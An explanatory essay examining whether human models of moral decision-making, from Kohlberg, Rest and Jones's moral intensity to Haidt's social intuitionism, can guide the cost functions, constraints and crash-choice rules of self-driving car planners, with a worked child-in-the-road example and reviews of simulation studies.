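# Can human models of ethical decision-making be transferred to self-driving cars?

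## What a self-driving car decides and what a model of human moral decision describes

In a self-driving car, software does all the driving, at least under set conditions. The software keeps choosing how much room to leave a cyclist and how fast to approach a crossing. Occasionally it has to choose between manoeuvres that all put somebody in danger. Psychologists have spent decades building models of how people make moral decisions, some emphasising conscious reasoning and others quick intuition. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into computers and robots, have asked whether such models could guide, or at least describe, what the car does.

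The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) counts a car as self-driving from Level 3 upwards. A Level 3 car drives itself in particular conditions, but a person must take over when the car signals them to. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within its permitted area or weather conditions, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere.

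Driverless taxis belong to Level 4, and in late 2026 they are an ordinary service in some cities. The largest American operator is Waymo, a sister company of Google. *美 웨이모는 도쿄·中바이두는 런던…韓 자율주행 어디까지 왔나* (설, 2026) reports that Waymo provides more than 500,000 rides a week across 15 US cities. Waymo opened its service to the general public in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026). Baidu runs a similar service in major Chinese cities and is testing cars in London. *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* (Hively, 2026) notes that Zoox and Tesla are expanding too. The driver-assistance system in Tesla's ordinary cars still needs constant supervision, so it falls outside the definition.

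The "set conditions" can shrink as well as grow. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market where it offered them, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

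### From sensor data to movement

Poszler describes the driving software as a sequence of sensing, planning and acting. A slightly finer division into perception, prediction, motion planning and control is useful here.

In the perception stage, the software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to work out where the car is, what surrounds it and where there is free space. In the prediction stage, it estimates where each surrounding object will be over the next few seconds. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait or step out, so a useful prediction includes a probability for each.

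The motion planner is the software that compares possible paths and speeds for the next few seconds and picks one. Poszler calls this step trajectory planning. The planner has to account for the vehicle's physical limits (a car at 50 km/h cannot turn at a right angle) and the predicted movements of everyone nearby. The control step then turns the chosen path into commands to the steering, brakes and motor. The cycle repeats many times a second with fresh sensor data, so no plan stays fixed for long.

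A common way for a motion planner to pick a path is a cost function, a formula that scores each possible path; the lowest score wins. A much simplified one might look like this:

cost = *a* × risk to people + *b* × time lost + *c* × discomfort + *d* × departure from traffic rules

The letters *a* to *d* are weights. For every candidate path, the planner calculates the four quantities, multiplies each by its weight and adds the results. Real cost functions have more terms but work the same way.

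### Where value judgements enter

Some inputs to that sum are facts, or at least estimates. Engineers can measure how likely the cyclist is to wobble, and their measurement can be wrong. For other inputs, no measurement could supply a right answer.

The choice of terms is one, because anything without a term in the formula has no influence on the path. If the only risk term is the total over everybody, the planner gives the same risk score to a path that spreads a given amount of risk over three people and one that puts it all on a single person. Poszler's proposed model for hazardous situations has separate weights for the total risk and for how unequally it is distributed, so an engineer has to specify how much each matters.

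Somebody also has to choose the weights. The ratio of *a* to *b* determines how much delay is acceptable for a given reduction in danger. Risks to different people can also be weighted differently. Poszler recalls that in 2016 a Mercedes-Benz representative announced that the company's cars would always put their passengers' safety ahead of that of people outside. In a cost function, that would mean giving passenger risk a heavier weight. Such choices can matter in ordinary driving as well as in crashes. Poszler also cites a 2014 Google patent on positioning a car within its lane to reduce the car's own exposure to risk. Moving a little further from a lorry on one side can bring the car a little closer to a cyclist on the other.

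Unlike a weight, a hard constraint removes a path before the planner scores it, however good the path would otherwise have been. If "never cross a solid line" is a soft constraint, the car may cross when doing so reduces risk enough, but a hard constraint rules out crossing however much risk it would avoid. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) matches this distinction to the one ethicists draw between absolute duties and prima facie duties, which hold unless something weightier overrides them. It adds that constraints may be as specific as a speed limit or as abstract as a ban on harming humans. Abstract constraints are much harder to code. Almost any movement of a car carries some chance of harm, so a literal ban would leave the planner no path, and engineers need a threshold instead. Poszler's model includes thresholds for the probability of a collision and for the estimated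 harm, and deciding where to set them is again a value judgement.

Training data brings in judgements that are harder to see. Perception usually relies on machine learning, in which software finds statistical patterns in large collections of examples, and a system best recognises the kinds of road user that appear most often in its examples. 설 contrasts the conventional modular design, which separates perception, judgement and control, with "end-to-end" designs, in which a single learned system goes from sensor data to driving. Hyundai plans to put an end-to-end system, Atria AI, into production cars in 2029. An inspector may find no line of code in such a system that sets the weight given to a cyclist's safety. The value judgement lies in the choice of recordings and in the target that engineers train the system to meet.

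A target can have consequences that nobody intended. In an example Poszler takes from Caballero and colleagues, cars designed to maximise survival in crashes might learn to hit motorcyclists who wear helmets rather than those who do not, because helmeted riders are more likely to survive. This would also give riders a reason not to wear helmets.

A car "decides" any of this only in a limited sense. Poszler defines ethical decision-making in a machine as only the processing by which the system arrives at a course of action with ethical consequences, and she leaves aside whether the machine understands anything. Wallach and Allen take a similar approach in *Moral Machines* with functional morality, the capacity to monitor and regulate behaviour in light of the harms it may cause or the duties it may neglect. A cost function with a risk term arguably provides a modest degree of this capacity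 already.

### Descriptive and normative models

A model of human moral decision starts from a situation as a person perceives it and ends in a judgement that something is right or wrong, or in an intention to act, rather than in a steering angle. More importantly, most such models are descriptive, meaning that they show how people decide, and not how they ought to decide, as a normative model would.

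Rhim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*, state explicitly that their model is descriptive. One of its propositions is that users from Eastern cultures will be more inclined than users from Western cultures to judge each case by its context. If true, this would be a fact about users, and would not settle whether a car in Seoul should drive by different rules from a car in Boston. Rhim and colleagues decline to say how cars ought to behave, partly because there have been too few crashes to learn from and partly because the public is still debating what behaviour is acceptable.

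Philosophers have long recognised the gap between the two kinds of model. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, wrote that the "ought" of ethics does not follow from the "is" of moral psychology, but they thought that designing a machine to act appropriately might depend on modelling what psychologists know about people. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) had anticipated the objection that this confuses the ethics people have with the ethics they should have. They answered that ruling psychology out from the start would also be taking a side, and prematurely, because nobody had yet settled how far good moral judgement depends on having the right emotional reactions. This is a reason to consider psychology, but it doesn't by itself show that any particular finding about people should be built into a car.

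### What "transfer" can mean

Much of the disagreement about transferring human models comes from using one word for three undertakings.

An engineer might use a human model as a specification for the software. If people in the model first notice a moral issue and then weigh principles, the engineer would give the car one module to detect moral issues and another to weigh principles. Poszler draws an analogy of this sort between deliberate human decision-making and what a self-driving car would need. The model has to be precise enough to run as software. A box labelled "moral judgement" is of little help to a programmer, who needs to know its inputs and outputs.

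Or the engineer might ignore the model and collect people's judgements. People say which of two outcomes they prefer, many thousands of times, and the software learns from their answers how to score outcomes. This method hardly depends on understanding how the respondents made up their minds, but it matters a great deal who they were, what the questions left out, and whether a car should repeat their answers.

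The model can also be used to explain or assess what the car does without being built into it. Rhim and colleagues want to predict which behaviour the public will find acceptable, and they put the technical implementation beyond the scope of their work. A model may work well for this purpose even if the car's software has nothing in common with it.

Human conduct can also serve more directly as a standard for machines. Allen, Varner and Zinser considered a "Moral Turing Test", in which a judge reads paired descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, and tries to identify the machine. If the judge does better than chance, the machine fails. They saw several problems with the test, including that being indistinguishable from a human may be too low a standard. This concern applies to self-driving cars, since a car that drove exactly as people do would presumably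 crash as often as they do.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

The terms machine ethics uses for ways of building such systems come largely from Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005). Their stated aim was to get artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents, and they held that different strategies need different criteria of success.

A top-down approach implements an ethical theory, such as a set of duties or utilitarianism, which ranks actions by the total good they produce. In a bottom-up approach, as Wallach and colleagues describe it, the system explores courses of action and learns from rewards for praiseworthy behaviour. Hybrids combine the two, and Allen, Smit and Wallach came to think that sophisticated moral machines may need them because both pure strategies have serious limits. Philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions,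 or none, and a theory that counts all the consequences of an act gives a computer an endless task. Bottom-up learning is modelled on how children acquire a sense of morality, a process that is not especially reliable even in children.

Self-driving cars may already be hybrids in a loose sense. Poszler notes that they might use machine learning to recognise and classify their surroundings, and explicit rules to make tactical decisions, including those with an ethical side.

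A "top-down" approach and the use of a human model as a specification draw on different sources. The first starts from a normative theory, such as utilitarianism, and the second from a psychologist's description of how people reason. Writing that description into a motion planner does not make it normative, even though the resulting code might look much like code based on utilitarianism.

### The trolley problem and the collision dilemma

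The best-known example in this literature is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five workers on the track ahead unless the driver steers it onto a branch line, where it will kill one. In later versions, a bystander at a switch makes the choice, or saving the five requires pushing someone off a bridge. People's intuitions differ between versions, although the choice is always between five deaths and one. Writers on self-driving cars turned this into the collision dilemma, an imagined case in which a crash is certain and the car can only choose who is harmed. Rhim and colleagues reproduce one from an earlier study of drivers. A small car veers into the path of a truck. If the truck brakes and turns, the two collide, killing the car's driver and slightly injuring the truck driver. If the truck leaves the road, it hits a utility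 pole, and only the truck driver is injured, but seriously. Participants know both outcomes for certain before they choose. Researchers disagree about whether we can learn much about real traffic from such cases.

### A child runs into the road

A scene with probabilities is closer to what a motion planner handles. The numbers here are invented and chosen only to keep the arithmetic short.

A self-driving car with one passenger is travelling along a two-way street when a child runs into the road as another car approaches from the opposite direction. The planner has two paths left, braking in its lane or braking and swerving over the centre line. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.5 probability of hitting the child, with harm 0.6 on a scale from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst. The passenger has a 0.1 probability of a slight injury, with harm 0.1, and the oncoming driver is in no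 danger. If the car swerves, the probability of hitting the child falls to 0.1, with harm 0.5, but the passenger and the oncoming driver each face a 0.15 probability of a crash with harm 0.8.

Risk here means the probability that a person is hit multiplied by the harm if they are hit. For the child, braking in lane gives a risk of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The same calculation gives the other figures.

| Path | Child | Passenger | Oncoming driver |
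|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Brake and swerve over the centre line | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Braking in lane puts nearly all the risk on the child. Swerving cuts the child's risk to a sixth, but it multiplies the passenger's by twelve and puts at risk a driver who would otherwise have faced none.

Even the multiplication involves a value judgment. It treats a 0.30 chance of the worst harm as equal to a 0.5 chance of a harm rated 0.6, and a parent might not. The table also omits facts that a human onlooker would probably mention straight away: a child is involved, the child ran out, the oncoming driver has done nothing wrong, and the swerve crosses a line that the car is normally supposed to stay behind.

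## The case for transferring models of moral reasoning

According to rationalist models, people reach a moral judgement by consciously working through the relevant considerations step by step. Programs consist of steps too, so these models seem the easiest to transfer to a self-driving car.

### Kohlberg, Rest and Jones

In *Moral Decision Making*, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) use psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development as their main example of the rationalist approach. Kohlberg gave children hypothetical dilemmas and asked them whether a character had acted rightly or wrongly, and why. He concluded that moral reasoning matures through three levels. At the pre-conventional level, people judge by what gets punished and what serves their own interests. At the conventional level, they have internalised society's rules and conform to them. At the post-conventional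 level, they reason from their own principles, which may depart from the law.

Kohlberg sorted people by the reasons they gave for their choices. A motion planner produces no reasons, so his scale does not properly apply to it, even where the software resembles one of his stages. Software trained with penalties for collisions looks pre-conventional, and software that keeps to the traffic code looks conventional. A car that crosses a solid line to save a life does what a post-conventional reasoner might do, but only because an engineer ranked lives above road markings.

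James Rest, a psychologist who built on Kohlberg's work, divided moral conduct into four components. A person recognises that a situation raises a moral issue, judges which action is right, forms an intention to take it, and acts. Intention is separate from judgment because people often know what is right but put something else first. Rhim and colleagues describe Rest's model as the foundation of most later ones, which keep the four components and add influences on them, such as a person's strength of will or the culture of their workplace.

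In 1991, Jones added moral intensity, a measure of how strongly a situation calls for a moral response. It was meant for people working in organisations. *Putting the Pieces Back Together* treats it as affecting all four of Rest's components. Moral intensity has six factors, and Rhim and colleagues give a driving example of each.

Magnitude of consequences is the total harm or benefit, so it is greater in a crash that kills somebody than in one that causes a minor injury. Social consensus is the degree to which people agree that an act is good or bad. More people would agree on protecting pedestrians who obey the law than on protecting a driver who caused the accident. Probability of effect covers the chance that the act takes place and the chance that it does the expected harm. A 10% chance of seriously injuring one passenger scores lower on this factor than the certainty of slightly injuring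 all of them.

Temporal immediacy is higher when the consequences come sooner. Cars that will harm 1% of road users within five years score higher than cars that will do so within twenty. Proximity is how close the decision-maker feels to the people affected, and is higher for a relative in the passenger seat than for a stranger in another vehicle. The last factor, concentration of effect, is higher when the same total harm is spread over fewer people. Rhim and colleagues' example, ten deaths compared with five, doesn't fit this definition because the total harm also changes. A better example would compare a crash that breaks one cyclist's leg with a crash that spreads the same total harm across a busload of passengers as bruises.

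Even in humans, some of the six factors have stronger evidence than others. In *Moral Intensity*, Kusyk and Schwartz (2025) reviewed 125 empirical papers and found that only two factors, magnitude of consequences and social consensus, had a consistent positive association with Rest's stages. Immediacy, concentration and probability had a moderate relationship, and proximity had a weak one.

### Why explicit reasoning might suit a car

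The best argument for transfer is that engineers have more time to reason about an emergency than drivers do. Human drivers tend to react by reflex within about two seconds, and Rhim and colleagues infer that nobody can hold them morally accountable for those reactions. A self-driving car's response comes from decisions that engineers made long before the emergency. They can spend months on a question that a driver has two seconds to answer, consult lawyers and the public, and change their minds. If deliberate reasoning is the better way to reach a moral decision, self-driving cars seem better placed than human drivers to benefit from it.

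Explicit steps also have practical advantages. A programmer can write them down and an inspector can read them. After a crash, an investigator can tell whether the software failed to detect a child, detected the child but gave the danger too little weight, or chose well but the car lost grip on a wet road. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, expect courts and the public to examine control algorithms this way whenever they lead to injury. Rhim and colleagues add that a formal specification would help cyclists and pedestrians understand what the cars around them will do.

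The argument doesn't require cars to understand morality. It does require the steps in the model to correspond to something in the software.

### Rest's four steps in the software

In Rest's model, a person has to recognise that a situation is a moral one. A self-driving car's perception and prediction systems can detect a child and estimate the child's position and likely path, but this doesn't identify the situation as moral. The nearest equivalent is a condition that triggers the car's ethical rules. *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated car that applies its ethical rules only when every available action leads to a collision. This is easy to code, but it treats every decision made while a crash is still avoidable as morally neutral, including how much room to leave a cyclist. The alternative is a planner whose cost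 function always includes a risk term. Such a planner doesn't need to recognise moral issues, because it treats every path as carrying some risk to somebody.

Judgement fits better, because the planner compares candidate paths and ranks them, which is at least the form of a judgement about what to do. However, most of the moral content comes from whoever chose the planner's terms and weights beforehand. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* calls it absurd to place a moral obligation not to kill on the car, but perfectly reasonable to question the engineers who chose its objectives.

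Rest's third step, forming the intention to act on a moral judgment, has almost no counterpart in a self-driving car. A person can judge that they ought to wait for a pedestrian and still pull out because they are late. In a planner, the scoring formula already includes a weight on lost time, and the car takes the path with the lowest score. There is no later stage at which convenience could override the judgment, so an engineer who built a separate "intention" module would have to invent a function for it, whether or not a car can have moral motivation.

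Rest's fourth step, action, corresponds to control, though people fail at it because they lose their nerve and cars because they skid. The car's planner can also allow for such failures in advance. De Moura and colleagues give each steering action a probability of 0.8 of working as intended and divide the rest between the neighbouring actions, so uncertainty about the fourth step already affects the second. Rest's steps also run in sequence from noticing to acting, whereas the software runs in a loop.

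### Scoring the child in the road

Jones's factors look more promising as planner inputs because several are quantities. The table applies them to the two paths in the scene, measuring harm to each person on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Factor | Brake in lane | Brake and swerve over the centre line |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | 0.6 for the child if hit, 0.1 for the passenger if injured | 0.5 for the child if hit, 1.6 in total for the two adults if the cars crash |
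| Probability of effect | 0.5 for the child, 0.1 for the passenger | 0.1 for the child, 0.15 for a crash between the cars |
| Concentration of effect | Nearly all the risk falls on the child | The risk falls on three people |
| Temporal immediacy | A second or two | A second or two |
| Social consensus | Unknown without asking people | Unknown without asking people |
| Proximity | Depends on whose feelings count | Depends on whose feelings count |

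Swerving is worse on magnitude, because a crash between the cars would badly hurt two people. Braking in lane is worse on probability and concentration. The two paths don't differ in immediacy. Total risk is nearly equal, at 0.31 for braking and 0.29 for swerving, so the decision depends on how much the other factors count.

Jones's model does not specify how much weight each factor should have. More of any factor means more moral intensity, but the model gives no way to weigh one factor against another. Two engineers can therefore apply it correctly and program the car differently. One who gives concentration a substantial weight will program the car to swerve, while another who expects wide agreement that a car should not endanger an uninvolved driver will program it to stay in its lane.

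Kusyk and Schwartz report how consistently each factor is associated with people's awareness, judgements, intentions and behaviour, which doesn't establish whether a car should consider it. Proximity may have little influence on people and still be something a car ought to consider, or the reverse. A planner also has no feelings of nearness, and using the passenger's would give more weight to the safety of whoever is inside the car.

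Another, more basic mismatch is that Jones designed moral intensity to measure how strongly a situation calls for a moral response, not to choose between two manoeuvres. This situation plainly calls for a moral response. The measure is still useful as a checklist, and it takes into account how concentrated the harm is, which a cost function that only adds up risk would miss.

### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

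Perhaps for this reason, engineers have mostly made little use of the psychology of reasoning. They have transferred the content of ethical theories, meaning philosophers' conclusions about which acts are right, but not the mental steps by which people reach those conclusions.

Gerdes and Thornton base their account of how this works on optimal control, a method in which software picks the steering, braking and acceleration that minimise a cost function. In their simplest example, the function penalises straying from the desired path and steering abruptly. Any other consequence can be added as another weighted term, so the method closely matches consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes.

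For duties, Gerdes and Thornton use constraints instead. They considered giving a collision a penalty a million times larger than that for a sharp turn, but rejected the idea, partly because a penalty that dwarfs all the others can make the calculation unstable and produce extreme steering commands. Such a penalty also obscures the designer's intention that the car should avoid the collision however sharply it has to turn.

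Sometimes no path satisfies all the constraints, but the car still has to do something. Gerdes and Thornton so use soft constraints, which the car meets whenever some path allows it. When no path does, each violation carries a very high penalty, and the sizes of the penalties set the order of priority. The car therefore follows duties until they conflict and then weighs one violation against another.

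Gerdes and Thornton propose an order of priorities modeled on the form of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding that would mean hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Avoiding other objects comes last. The rules refer to collisions rather than injuries because a laser scanner can roughly classify an object but cannot measure how badly a crash would hurt someone. Gerdes and Thornton accept that this will sometimes give a worse result overall, for example when the car causes great damage to property to spare a pedestrian a minor injury.

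In the scene with the child, these rules favour swerving, which lowers the probability of hitting a pedestrian from 0.5 to 0.1. They would still favour it if the oncoming vehicle were a full minibus.

Gerdes and Thornton let human behaviour influence how their car treats traffic law. Drivers cross a double yellow line to get past a parked van and go slightly over the speed limit. They treat the law as one consideration among several, and a car that treated it as absolute might hold up traffic. In one simulation, an obstacle blocks the car's lane. If the lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and stays there, and the two together form a bigger obstacle for everyone else. If the boundaries are soft constraints and the road is a passing zone, the car passes on the left, provided nothing is coming. Where passing would be dangerous, it can use the hard shoulder.

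Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, took the work closer to everyday driving. Her speed controller adjusts the car's acceleration based on its current estimate of whether a pedestrian will cross, and she tested it on a real vehicle on a closed course.

Other groups have encoded other moral theories. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* adds an ethical constraint to an ordinary planning problem and tests versions of the constraint based on divine command theory, prima facie duties and virtue ethics. In driving simulations, the resulting behaviour was the best available that met the moral requirements.

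Software versions of ethical theories vary a good deal in how much of the original theory they keep. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained software on 200 imagined crashes in which it could keep its course or swerve to either side. Their version of Kant's ethics made "maintain course" the right answer in all 200, so software could get a perfect score by always giving that answer and ignoring its input. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the condition only as a check that the training worked. Their version contains nothing of Kant's account of how a rational person tests their reasons for acting.

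The utilitarian version, which minimises the number of pedestrians hit, was at least a non-trivial task. The software reached a peak accuracy of 90.3% when trained directly on the rule, but agreed with the rule in only 42.5% of test cases when its training signal came mostly from human raters' preferences. There were only two raters, so we can't infer much about people in general from the drop. Still, the comparison suggests that software can fairly easily be taught a theory's verdicts when someone has already worked them out.

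### Three choice rules in one simulated crash

de Moura and colleagues went furthest in comparing theories within a single planner. They used a Markov decision process, a standard way of modelling choices whose results are partly a matter of chance. It consists of a set of states, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward for each step, and a discount on later rewards. A state here is the car's position, direction, speed and steering angle. An action combines one of three accelerations with one of five rates of steering. In normal driving the reward favours progress along the route and subtracts penalties for breaking traffic rules or getting too close to others.

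When every action leads to a crash, the software instead estimates the harm to each road user by multiplying their change in velocity on impact by a figure for their physical vulnerability. It weights this harm by the probability of each outcome to get an expected harm, then applies one of three rules.

The utilitarian rule picks the action with the smallest total expected harm. The egalitarian rule multiplies each road user's expected harm by a measure of how far it lies from the average, which penalizes uneven distributions, and picks the action with the smallest sum. The contractarian rule, which draws on John Rawls's theory of justice, starts from the action that distributes harm most equally, then looks for one that reduces the largest individual harm without increasing anybody else's.

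In the test, two pedestrians stepped out, the car moved into the opposite lane to avoid them, and another vehicle suddenly appeared in front of it. The car hit a pedestrian under all three rules, at 4.0 metres per second with the contractarian rule, 3.1 with the utilitarian and 4.5 with the egalitarian.

Some of this agreement comes from assuming that a pedestrian is no more fragile than a car. The speeds were too low for the available fatality statistics to separate the two, so de Moura and colleagues set the vulnerability figure to one for everybody. This understated the harm of swerving towards pedestrians.

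The egalitarian policy produced an odder result. It selected an action with expected harms of 0.43 for the car, 0.82 for the other vehicle, and 4.91 and 4.60 for the two pedestrians. It rejected an action with expected harms of 0.39, 0.74, 4.69 and 0, which would have been better for every road user and spared the second pedestrian entirely. The policy selected hitting both pedestrians because that spread the harm more equally. This illustrates the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism. De Moura and colleagues note that this policy did the most harm of the three and suggest that a different formula might work better.

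In the case of the child in the road, the car would swerve under all three rules. Swerving has a lower total risk than staying in the lane (0.29 against 0.31), a lower maximum individual risk (0.12 against 0.30) and a much more even distribution of risk. But a small change in the estimates would reverse the utilitarian choice. If the probability of a crash with the oncoming car were 0.17 instead of 0.15, a difference no current sensor could reliably detect, the total for swerving would rise to 0.32 and the utilitarian rule would keep the car in its lane. The other two rules would still favour swerving.

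As written, the software would not apply the rules in that scene, because neither path makes a crash certain. It would choose a path using its ordinary reward, which penalizes entering the opposite lane and has weights that de Moura and colleagues tuned by trial and error for their own test.

Their results also qualify the claim that a car has time to reason. Engineers have time when they design the car, but the car has very little on the road. The planner looked only two seconds ahead. Adding one more step to its horizon let it avoid a crash in one run, but increased the total computing time from about 60 seconds to about 802.

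Three years later, some of the same researchers questioned whether it makes sense to call such a car an "artificial moral agent". In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) also propose a strategy that describes the risk of possible accidents using only parameters fixed in advance.

### A language model guided by Confucian principles

Large language models have made it possible to transfer something closer to reasoning, because they can write out considerations before choosing an action. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes CPW-Drive, a system of this kind built around Confucian thought.

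The researchers began with 131 Confucian and related classics. A language model extracted keywords, and the researchers reduced the 40 most frequent to ten principles, including benevolence, propriety, moderation and trustworthiness. They then selected 135 representative scenes from more than 3,000 simulated ones. For each scene, the language model identified the relevant principles, wrote a line of reasoning and chose an action. One of the researchers, who holds a doctorate in Chinese philosophy, corrected the results.

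At each step while driving, the system retrieves the three stored cases whose traffic most resembles the current scene, based on where the surrounding vehicles are and where they will be one second later. It never looks up the classics themselves during the drive. The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, receives these cases with a description of the scene, writes out its reasoning, and picks one of five actions: change lane left, change lane right, speed up, slow down, or carry on.

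Bi and colleagues tested CPW-Drive in a highway simulator, with 200 runs of 30 decisions in each of three traffic settings. A run succeeded if the car finished without a collision. As traffic became more complex, CPW-Drive succeeded in 93%, 86% and 72% of runs, compared with 85%, 63.5% and 47% for the best of three earlier language-model systems. CPW-Drive was also slower relative to the traffic around it.

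Variants of the system help to show where the gain came from.

| Guidance given to the language model | Four lanes, lightest traffic | Five lanes, denser | Five lanes, densest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with Confucian principles | 93.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% |
| The same scenes without the principles | 85.5% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Cases with general safety rules | 88.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% |
| Cases without principles, plus an instruction to drive conservatively | 93.0% | 76.0% | 55.0% |
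| No cases | 84.0% | 70.0% | 57.0% |

The principles seem to improve results by five to nine percentage points on the same scenes, and generic caution doesn't explain the gain. An instruction to drive conservatively worked as well as the principles in light traffic but much worse in heavy traffic, and it slowed the car considerably. However, removing the principles also changed the reasoning and actions stored in the cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the principles themselves. In the densest traffic, the five-point difference is smaller than the variation between rounds of the same system.

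It is also hard to tell how much the philosophy affects a given decision. In one published example, a vehicle in the left lane is 4.2 metres ahead and the car's own lane is clear for more than 40 metres. In the language model's written reasoning, wisdom and propriety count against moving left, and moderation favours staying put. The 4.2-metre gap is enough to rule out the lane change without these Confucian principles. The experiment also doesn't establish that the written reasoning determined the action.

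Still, of these systems, this one comes closest to following Rest's sequence, going from a described situation through stated reasons to a chosen act. It drove on simulated highways with no pedestrians, and even with its best guidance it crashed in 28% of runs in the densest traffic.

### If people don't reason this way

All of this assumes that explicit reasoning is worth copying, but many psychologists doubt that people do much of it. In *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*, which is about AI that advises doctors, Lozano (2026) lists four criticisms of the rationalist models. Moral situations are often ambiguous, and people lack the information the models assume they have. People also deliberate much less before responding than the models suggest. Each person constructs their own interpretation of the problem and responds to that. And, as the psychologist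 Jonathan Haidt argues, people may judge first and reason afterwards to justify the judgement.

An engineer can reply that none of this matters, because a poor description of people may still be a good design for a machine. Pocket calculators don't multiply the way schoolchildren do, and nobody considers that a flaw.

This answers two of the criticisms rather well. People deliberate little, and often only after the fact, but that doesn't stop a planner from computing its scores before it moves. If anything, it is a reason to want software that deliberates before acting, as people mistakenly believe they do.

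Ambiguity is a problem for cars as well, though. Gerdes and Thornton chose rules about collisions because a car lacks the information to apply rules about harm. Whoever decides how the software represents a scene also has to interpret it. De Moura and colleagues, for example, represent each vehicle by a single expected harm and ignore how many people are inside, so however carefully the car calculates, it counts a family of five the same as a lone driver.

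If explicit steps are good because people can inspect and correct them, as in this reply, then it no longer matters that Rest found them in human beings, and an engineer could just as well use another sequence that is easier to check. Rest's model supplies only the order of the steps, so the standards that the software applies at the judgement step have to come from philosophy, law or public decision.

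Rest's and Jones's models may describe the engineers better than the car. An engineer who sets the weight on pedestrian risk has time to recognise a moral issue, judge it, and put safety ahead of a launch date, but may fail at any of these steps. The decision scores low on Jones's factors because the harm is months or years away, its probability on any one trip is tiny, and the victims are strangers scattered over many cities. His model would predict that choosing the weight feels much less like a moral decision than swerving does, even though the weight affects far more people.

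## The case for transferring moral intuitions

Haidt objects to rationalist models because, in his own model, people judge first and look for reasons afterwards. If he is right, engineers who transfer the reasoning are transferring the part of the process that matters least. They could instead transfer the quick reactions that come before it. People can't write these reactions down as a list of steps, but they produce them readily and in large numbers, so engineers can collect them and fit software to them.

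### Haidt's six links

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) defined a moral intuition as a moral judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of approval or disapproval but no awareness of having searched for or weighed evidence. Haidt counted both intuition and reasoning as cognition, so he was not contrasting emotion with thought. Intuition is quick and effortless, and people are aware only of its result, whereas reasoning is slow, takes effort and has at least some steps they can observe.

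Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model has four main links and two rarer ones. Suppose Anna and Ben are waiting for a bus when a self-driving taxi squeezes past a cyclist.

Anna feels at once that this was wrong, which is the intuitive judgement link. When Ben asks her why, she looks for arguments to support the judgement she has already made, such as that the gap was under a metre and that the cyclist might have wobbled. Haidt called this the post hoc reasoning link. Putting those arguments to Ben is reasoned persuasion. Haidt thought that arguments rarely persuade by their logic, and that the ones that work do so by triggering a new intuition in the listener. For example, Ben might picture his daughter on the bicycle. He might also come to disapprove because his friend does, without hearing any argument, which is social persuasion.

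The two rarer links involve private reasoning. In reasoned judgement, a person uses logic to override an intuition, mostly when the intuition is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare. They may still have the old intuition while expressing a different view. In private reflection, thinking about a case triggers a second intuition that conflicts with the first, as when Anna imagines herself as a passenger on the way to hospital. She then goes with the stronger intuition or uses a rule to choose between them. Rationalist models such as Kohlberg's focus on these two links.

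So Haidt did give reasoning an influence on moral judgement, but mainly an influence on other people's judgements.

### The evidence and the rationalists' replies

Much of Haidt's evidence comes from outside morality. In one experiment, people took a placebo pill that supposedly produced the same symptoms as electric shock, and then tolerated four times as much shock as people without the pill. Only a quarter of them said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. The others made up explanations, such as having got used to shocks from building radios as a boy. For evidence closer to morality, Haidt cited patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex. They still knew the moral rules and could solve hypothetical dilemmas, but they had lost their emotional responses and made disastrous decisions in real life. An advocate of transferring intuitions might worry that a planner given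 only rules, however complete, would also make disastrous decisions.

The best-known evidence comes from a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An experimenter rebutted each objection that participants raised. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that only 20% of participants accepted the siblings' conduct at the start and 32% did at the end. Many eventually admitted that they had no explanation but still insisted that the siblings had done wrong, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

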